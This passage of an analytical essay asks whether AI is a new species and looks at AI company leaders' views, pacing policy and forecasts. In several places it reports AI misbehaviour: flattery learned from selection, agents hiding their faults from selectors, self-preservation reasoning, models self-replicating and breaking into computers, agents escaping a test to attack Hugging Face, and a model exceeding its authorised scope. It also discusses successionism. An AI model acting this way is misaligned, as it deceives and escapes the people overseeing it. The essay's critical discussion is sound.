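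They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is much less cautious. It argues that people need not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate them, because selecting AI for usefulness makes it submissive and inclined to flatter.

Flattery is a problem for this view. Developers wanted helpful models and rewarded answers that people liked, and some models learned to tell people what they wanted to hear. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* explains that Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from unconscious selection, in which traits build up without anyone planning it. Flattery fits the second kind because developers bred a trait they never chose, and Hendrycks fears the same thing on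 a larger scale.

An agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Their reasoning about evolution is sound, but training might still produce a deceptive agent without generations of gradual selection. They accept that, after a catastrophe, it would be little consolation that natural selection was not the cause.

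Another argument for self-preserving AI, which doesn't involve evolution, is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) objects that this argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. But even if Russell is right, protecting itself to achieve a goal would not make a machine a member of a species.

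Hendrycks and his critics agree that AI would be dangerous if it copied itself and competed for resources without human control. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *PNAS* that this might happen soon. They contrasted a "breeder" setting, in which people control reproduction, with an open "ecosystem". The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* repeats their suggestion that such AI could be a "Life 2.0". Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how it might adapt quickly by finding useful code and adding it to its own, as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other bacteria.

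Boudry replied that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that even careful breeders judge a complex AI mainly by its behaviour, so they could miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accepted that these abilities did not come from evolution.

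A feral population of AIs would need to do more than copy itself. Exact copies don't vary, so selection couldn't favor some over others. The copies would have to change in ways that later copies inherit, perhaps by rewriting their own harness as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. They would also have to find chips and electricity and keep people from shutting them down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, but they wouldn't found a feral population unless they also reproduced.

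*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for regulators to use measurements to judge when a system has come too close to this point. An obvious choice is the average number of lasting copies that each copy makes without human help, a measure borrowed from the study of epidemics. If it stayed above 1, the population of copies would grow.

AI may also stop being domesticated while still inside the companies that build it. By Anthropic's count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the research that shapes its successors. If models came to choose which successors to build, people would no longer be the breeders. Boudry and Friederich point out that an intelligent AI could plan ahead, so this selection would not be blind. But planning makes selection safe only if the AI's aims are good, and people would have less say over those aims.

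### Hinton's two kinds of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks digital minds differ in kind from human ones. He gave his reasons in *Two Paths to Intelligence*, a 2023 lecture at Cambridge, shortly after he left Google.

One reason to compare AI to a new species is that a digital mind can survive its hardware. A model consists of numbers, so engineers can save them and run the same model on another computer if the first is destroyed. A person's knowledge depends on connections between particular brain cells and is lost when those cells die.

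The other reason is that identical copies can learn separately and pool what they learn. Suppose one of a model's weights is 0.50. Training one copy on chemistry raises the weight by 0.04, and training another on law lowers it by 0.02. Software averages the two changes and sets the weight to 0.51 in both copies. It does this repeatedly for every weight, until each copy has learned from both subjects. This works because each weight has the same function in both copies. No two brains match in this way, so a chemist can't copy her neural connections into a lawyer's brain and has to explain chemistry in words.

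Speech conveys information slowly. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages conveyed about 39 bits a second on average. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, contains 16 trillion bits.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send 16 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | about 13,000 years |
| Fast data-centre link | 400 billion | 40 seconds |

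The link between two copies of a model is about ten billion times as fast as speech, but that figure exaggerates the advantage. Not all the bits in a model's weights are useful knowledge, and a listener who already knows a lot can learn something important from a short sentence. The copies also need many rounds of averaging to learn a subject, while a person may need to hear a fact only once.

During training, thousands of chips routinely process different text and pool the resulting changes to the model's weights. After release, however, the weights normally stay fixed, so a million copies talking to a million users have no changes to pool. When copies work together as agents, they mostly exchange text, as people do, though they can read and write it much faster. Hinton's argument would matter far more if companies let models keep learning after release.

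Hendrycks quotes Hinton's conclusion that it is "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". But Hinton's argument fits badly with the Darwinian one, because copies that share everything they learn don't vary. Natural selection would have no differences between them to act on, though it could still act on differences between companies' models. It is also unclear whether a thousand such copies are a thousand individuals or one. Hinton gives good reasons to think that digital minds could be powerful and strange, but sharing everything they learn also makes them less like a species.

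### A library, a market or part of ourselves

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans reject the comparison with a living thing. Their 2025 paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, usually in simplified form. A price, for example, compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which a shopper can act on without knowing any of those people.

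Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and on the ratings workers gave the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues think people mistake this for a conversation with someone because stories have always passed on information through invented characters, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

The comparison explains where a model's knowledge comes from better than the species metaphor does. It also raises questions which that metaphor hides, such as who profits from other people's writing and whether everyone will start to write alike. Suleyman made a similar point himself when he ended his talk with "AI is us".

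But Farrell and colleagues go too far when they contrast such technologies with intelligent agents, which act on a changing world, revise their models of it and form new goals. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Farrell and Shalizi, still calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. By then developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to act, and Astra later worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by trial and error. Astra did not choose to play them, so Farrell and Shalizi may be right that such models are not self-motivated. But a company is also a social technology, built from the knowledge of many people, and it can pursue a goal for decades. A model could likewise be both a summary of human culture and an agent.

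Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google proposes that people and machines are merging into a larger whole. In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, he argues that evolution's largest advances came when separate organisms joined. The cells of plants and animals, for example, began when one simple cell took in another, which became a permanent part of it. He sees humanity and its technology as already dependent on each other in this way, and AI as an extension of that dependence.

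He also treats life as a kind of computation. In a 2024 experiment, he and his colleagues started with a large collection of short random programs. Their software repeatedly joined two of them into one program that could overwrite itself, ran it, and split it again. In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over, though nobody had written one. This counts a little against Suleyman's confidence that replication won't emerge by accident. However, a 64-byte program can copy itself far more easily than a model with a trillion weights can.

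The biologists Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith proposed a test for this kind of merger in 1995. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* quotes their criterion that, after the change, things that once reproduced independently "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit". People and AI don't meet it because people can still have children without AI, even though AI depends entirely on people for its chips, power and successors.

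*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) sees early signs of a merger between humans and AI in people's growing dependence on it. Dependence alone does not show a merger, since people also depend on writing without forming one organism with their books. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates changes in how information is stored and passed on from changes that create a new kind of individual. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included human language in their original list of major transitions, but critics objected that it had changed only how information is stored and passed on. AI could therefore matter as much as language did without producing a new organism.

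### Intelligence, agency, life and consciousness

People who call AI a species often move between life, intelligence, consciousness and the ability to plan, though these properties can exist separately. Moss is alive but not intelligent, and a newborn is probably conscious but can't plan.

| Property | Rough meaning | Evidence in AI by late 2026 | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Achieving goals in many situations | Strong but uneven | Kokotajlo, for his warning about power |
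| Agency | Choosing actions to reach a goal | Strong for goals that people assign, weak for goals of its own | Vinge, who thought the machine would stop being a tool |
| Life | Maintaining itself and reproducing, with inherited variation | Weak, because people do nearly all of this for it | Anyone who means "species" literally |
| Consciousness | Having experiences | No agreed test | Anyone who thinks AI can suffer |

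The literal claim that AI is a new species depends on AI being alive, or at least reproducing, and the evidence for this is the weakest. The claim doesn't depend on intelligence or consciousness, so a brilliant or moving conversation with a chatbot doesn't support it. The looser claim, that AI is a new kind of being rather than a tool, depends mainly on agency. The evidence for agency is stronger, but a model's behavior on tasks that people assign can't show whether it has purposes of its own. Better evidence would be a model that kept pursuing the same goal across many unrelated tasks, even though nobody had trained it to and developers had tried to stop it.

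Consciousness matters to how people should treat AI. If AI can suffer, people may have duties to it whether or not it is a species, just as they have duties to mules, which usually can't reproduce.

In August 2025 Suleyman warned about AI that only appears to be conscious. Suleyman (2025), in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, predicted that developers could build it within two or three years by combining these ingredients:

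- fluent language and an empathetic personality
- a long and accurate memory
- claims to have experiences and a sense of self
- apparent desires, such as curiosity
- the ability to set goals and act on them with little supervision

He wrote that there was "zero evidence" that existing models were conscious. He feared that many people would believe they were anyway, grow dependent on their AI and campaign for its rights. As with self-replication, he thought such AI would appear only if people built it. He wanted companies to build AI "for people; not to be a person", and has since called for a "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control.

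Much of this list also appears in his TED talk, where he gave memory, personality and independent action as reasons to stop calling AI a tool and predicted that people would come to see AIs as companions. A year later he was warning about the impression that AI is conscious. The two positions are consistent, because he never said that the digital species was conscious, but his metaphor helps to create that impression, since a listener might understandably think that a species of companions has feelings.

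Suleyman is right that a model's claims about its own feelings show little. It has learned from countless human descriptions of pain and joy, so it could produce convincing ones whether or not it feels anything. For the same reason, "zero evidence" of AI consciousness is less reassuring than it sounds. He cites a survey that lists 22 theories of consciousness, and scientists who can't agree on what would count as evidence can't conclude much from finding none. He also borrows the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that simulating a storm doesn't make it rain inside the computer. That holds for rain, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and the theories disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like calculation.

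*Mustafa Suleyman's "Seemingly Conscious AI" post*, a reply on LessWrong, separates his forecast from his recommendations. Someone can accept the forecast and still reject his view that research on the welfare of AI models is "premature, and frankly dangerous". Such research might be the only way to find out whether the appearance of consciousness is false.

Companies can't easily leave out memory and independent action because, as Suleyman admits, these also make an assistant more useful. They could train models to deny having feelings, which would be easy and would probably weaken the illusion that the models have them. But if a future model did have feelings, the same training would teach it to deny them.

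## What the leaders of AI companies argue, gain and predict

Suleyman wants people to stay in charge of AI. Others who expect AI to surpass humans hope to merge with it or share in the wealth it creates, and a few would let it take over.

### Succession

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading intelligence. Its best-known defender is a scientist, not a chief executive. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued as follows:

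1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can impose a single decision about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI, or to people who have augmented themselves with it, and he thinks people should be proud of this. He regards the change as a new stage in the history of the universe, because living things copy themselves without knowing how they work, whereas people will design AI and understand it.

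Steps 1 and 4 are the weakest. Against step 1, countries can cooperate without a world government, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Against step 4, power also depends on law, property and numbers, which is why the cleverest people rarely run countries. Even if succession were inevitable, it would not have to be good, and people could still try to delay it, as doctors do with death. The main objection to welcoming succession is that the successors might have no experiences, so nothing would matter to them. There is no agreed test for consciousness in AI, so humanity could give up its future to such machines without knowing it.

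Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a party at which Page told Musk that digital life was a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page accused Musk of being "speciesist", or of giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Musk often repeats the story and says the quarrel was one reason he helped found OpenAI. The story flatters Musk, and accounts disagree about the year, but Tegmark says he witnessed the argument.

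Page's accusation of speciesism doesn't support succession. If AI has interests, avoiding speciesism would mean counting them alongside human ones. That wouldn't require humans to let AI replace them, just as giving full weight to a pig's suffering doesn't require letting pigs replace people.

Few heads of AI companies defend succession openly, but critics accuse some of them of drifting towards it. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz describes a debate in November 2026 about "Handoverism", in which many people claimed that Anthropic plans to hand power to its AI. Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan at all.

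### Merger and shared abundance

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He thought humans could either merge with digital intelligence or be its "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He thought it could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and that phones and social media had already begun it. He later co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company in which OpenAI invested.

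Merging humans with AI would prevent conflict only if the human part kept some influence. People communicate far more slowly than computers, so a merged mind would often have to wait for its human part. A company could avoid the delay by running the AI alone, and merged people would then have to compete with that faster AI. Friendship with a chatbot is even less of a safeguard, because the company that owns the chatbot may have different aims from the user.

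By June 2025, Altman was writing more about abundance than about humans merging with machines. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He wanted developers to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

Abundance from AI would not necessarily reach everyone. Workers can bargain for a good wage because employers need them, and they would lose that power if AI could do their jobs. Altman's plan therefore needs governments, or the companies themselves, to spread the gains, but companies that have raised money by promising enormous profits have a strong reason not to share them.

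### An instrument under human control

Hassabis hopes people will use AI to end disease and poverty and to settle in space. The Week's *The god in the machine* quotes him as calling this "an era of maximum human flourishing".

Suleyman set out a more restricted version in his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wants systems that far exceed people at particular problems, such as diagnosing disease, but have limited autonomy. He asks how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than humans, and writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. He therefore proposes not building one. But a rival might build it anyway and win his customers, so his plan probably needs laws that bind every company.

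Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" of society to AI on 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his claim that models are now intelligent enough to surpass humans in every field and lack only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He expects them to automate AI research soon because he considers that work much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

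This inference is weak. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, much AI research has no exact statement to prove and no program that can check the answer. A task that is easier for a clever person can still be harder to automate. Wang's "experimentation" may also be a large gap, since experiments use scarce chips.

Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, but he did not say that Meta would stop trying to build one. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, objected that Wang gave "no hint of what alternative he has in mind". Wang did praise a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that labs use most of their compute to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI. That proposal is specific, but it would also suit Meta, which has billions of users and trails the leading labs.

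Even if people can control superintelligence, it matters who those people are. Kokotajlo fears a superintelligence that obeys a handful of people, and this concern applies to Hassabis's and Suleyman's plans as much as to anyone's. The safety of an obedient AI depends entirely on the people who give it orders, unless courts, elections or other institutions can restrain them.

### Why they build what they call dangerous

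Most of these leaders have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. One of their reasons for building it anyway is that somebody else would if they didn't. Wang calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy", and he has a point. Training a frontier model takes so much money and so many chips that a few companies and governments could stop it if they agreed. The belief can also be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too.

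But a company that stopped alone would probably achieve little. Dace's *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down* summarises Anthropic's warning that if one side paused with no way to verify that others had too, the least cautious developers could end up in front. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it also supports seeking an agreement. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that giving up on international policy too early is "a loser attitude" and that China is also worried about the risks.

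Anthropic's main argument is that careful builders make the whole industry safer, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. However, a strong new competitor also makes the other companies hurry.

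Suppose that without Anthropic there would be a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that Anthropic has a one in four chance of reaching superintelligence first, and would halve the risk if it did.

- If its rivals don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.75 percent.
- If competition makes every company's work a quarter more dangerous, the risk rises to 8.75 × 1.25, or about 10.9 percent.

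On these numbers, Anthropic does more harm than good if it raises the danger of the race by more than about 14 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, so we can't tell from its good intentions whether founding it was a good idea. Anthropic could also influence safety more than this example allows, because rivals may copy its safety practices even if it never comes first.

The remaining reason is AI's potential benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. This claim is bolder than the one in his 2024 essay, where the 5 to 10 years would start only once powerful AI existed.

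The benefits of AI are a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 60 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. According to CBS News, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. If he is even roughly right, a year of useful safety research could easily justify the delay.

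### Pacing the frontier

Amodei accepted part of this reasoning in September 2026. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned group of them could do. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

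He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the company had not promised to slow down.

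*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. But President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The evaluators have arrived, but Mowshowitz thinks they have less access than employees because the companies still want to protect their trade secrets.

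Anthropic slowed down a little in the autumn, delaying its next model's pretraining (the main and most expensive stage of training) by at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which nobody may use the model for research into making its successors more capable.

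In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called for the law to go further, with compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

The length of the wait matters. Anthropic released major models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. A 14-day wait would take up part of such an interval, but a 60-day wait could outlast it, so Anthropic would often have to do its research with an older model. The six-week delay is also modest. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and all progress stopped for six weeks, it would still improve its models about 1.8 times as fast as before over the year. Not all progress stopped, because smaller research projects continued.

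Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Some Democrats want to go much further, including Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei hasn't explained how he would find that out in time.

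### Money that depends on the story

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, between the first essay and the second, and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a public offering. The shares sold for $83 and closed the day at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would still leave them about $30 billion.

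*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. But the company has committed to buying nearly $900 billion of computing, about 20 years of revenue at that rate. It can afford this only if revenue keeps growing very fast, so investors have to believe that much more capable AI is coming.

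Newer companies depend even more on the story. Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, and little of that valuation would make sense if self-improvement soon stalled. GV, one of its lead investors, sums up the idea in a post titled *Recursive Superintelligence* as "AI is code, and now AI can code", and says the first goal is a system with the ability of 50,000 PhDs. Discovery Loop, Dean's company, has money and computing power from Google, and Axios names Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures as its lead investors. Google's parent, Alphabet, has also invested in Anthropic, and GV is its venture-capital arm, so Alphabet can profit whichever of these companies succeeds.

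### Hype and sincerity

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate what AI can do in order to attract money, while others think they exaggerate the danger in order to get rules that would keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" as part of a strategy to capture the company's regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

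Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, criticised the bill for overriding important parts of state law and making it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei's November essay took the better position that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Amodei answered Calvin by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced some of the decisions.

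The training delay shows how hard such evidence is to judge. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company had already disclosed a delay as a business risk in its October papers for investors. But a false statement in those papers would expose Anthropic to legal action, so the delay was probably real. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the second essay. Index funds, which had to buy the stock that day, probably caused some of the rise, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

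Decisions are better evidence of sincerity when they sacrifice revenue or a lead over competitors. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Both companies gave up some revenue, though a model that ignored its instructions could have cost OpenAI far more in lawsuits and lost customers. By late November, OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2.

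Some employees gave up much more relative to what they had. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, about ten weeks before Anthropic went public. These resignations are strong evidence that some insiders believe the warnings, but weaker evidence of what the leaders who stayed believe.

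Neither sincerity nor a financial interest determines whether a claim is true. The Riemann proof helped Anthropic's reputation the day after the company's listing, but it is valid, and anyone can confirm this by running the checkers. Motive matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Claude's share of Anthropic's research, because a company can choose which figures to publish. Critics have interests too. LeCun runs a company that would gain if language models failed, and Sacks belonged to a government that wanted faster development. The sensible response to such interests is to ask for better evidence, such as forecasts with dates.

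### The forecasting record

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020: AI will be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024: AI will probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in a year | Too early |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that can find novel insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Right |
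| *AI 2027*, April 2025: AI will exceed the best human coders by March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3 percent chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | It reached gold standard in July 2025 |

Musk has repeatedly pushed back his predicted date for AI that is smarter than any human. At Davos in January 2026, he said it might arrive by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest. Someone who keeps predicting an event within two years will eventually be right if it ever happens, so his latest forecast should count for very little.

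Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Even at Anthropic, where his forecast was most likely to come true, Favaro and Clark put Claude's share of merged code at just over 80 percent in May 2026, 14 months after he made it. He had claimed in October 2025 that Anthropic had already reached 90 percent. The two figures may count different things, but the later one casts doubt on his claim. He was still right that AI would soon write most of the code at a leading lab, which many programmers thought absurd in early 2025.

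Altman's forecast clearly came true, with the unit distance result in May 2026 and several larger results later. It was also fairly safe, because Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve's new way of multiplying matrices a month before he wrote, so such a system arguably already existed. In the same post he said that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027, which will be a harder test of his forecasting.

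*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI that takes over its own research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It predicts a system that would do the work of 50,000 coders at 30 times their speed. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's own median date was 2028. In early 2026 he and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. If that pace had continued, the scenario's March 2027 milestone would have come about a year late.

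The scenario has been more accurate since. It predicted that AI would make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, twice as fast later and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was a twofold speedup. The two measures are not quite the same, but the match is still impressive for a forecast made 18 months earlier. The scenario also predicted that the stock market would rise by 30 percent in 2026, which looks unlikely because US share indexes were at seven-month lows in November.

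Cautious forecasters have made large mistakes in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The experts estimated an 8.6 percent chance that an AI would achieve a gold-standard result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters estimated 2.3 percent. The experts' median date for this result was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, so they expected to wait about 8 and 13 years for something that took 3. In proportion, that is a larger error than Amodei's. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests.

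Longer forecasts have also moved a great deal. The Week cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the institute's current expert panel has a median date of 2050 for AGI, if AGI arrives this century. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. That definition explains part of the gap between 2050 and the dates company leaders give, but the institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

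Amodei's September essay contains a forecast that people can check much sooner. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of badly aligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That period ends in September 2027. He predicted an ability rather than an attack, so a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong. Someone will have to test for the ability safely.
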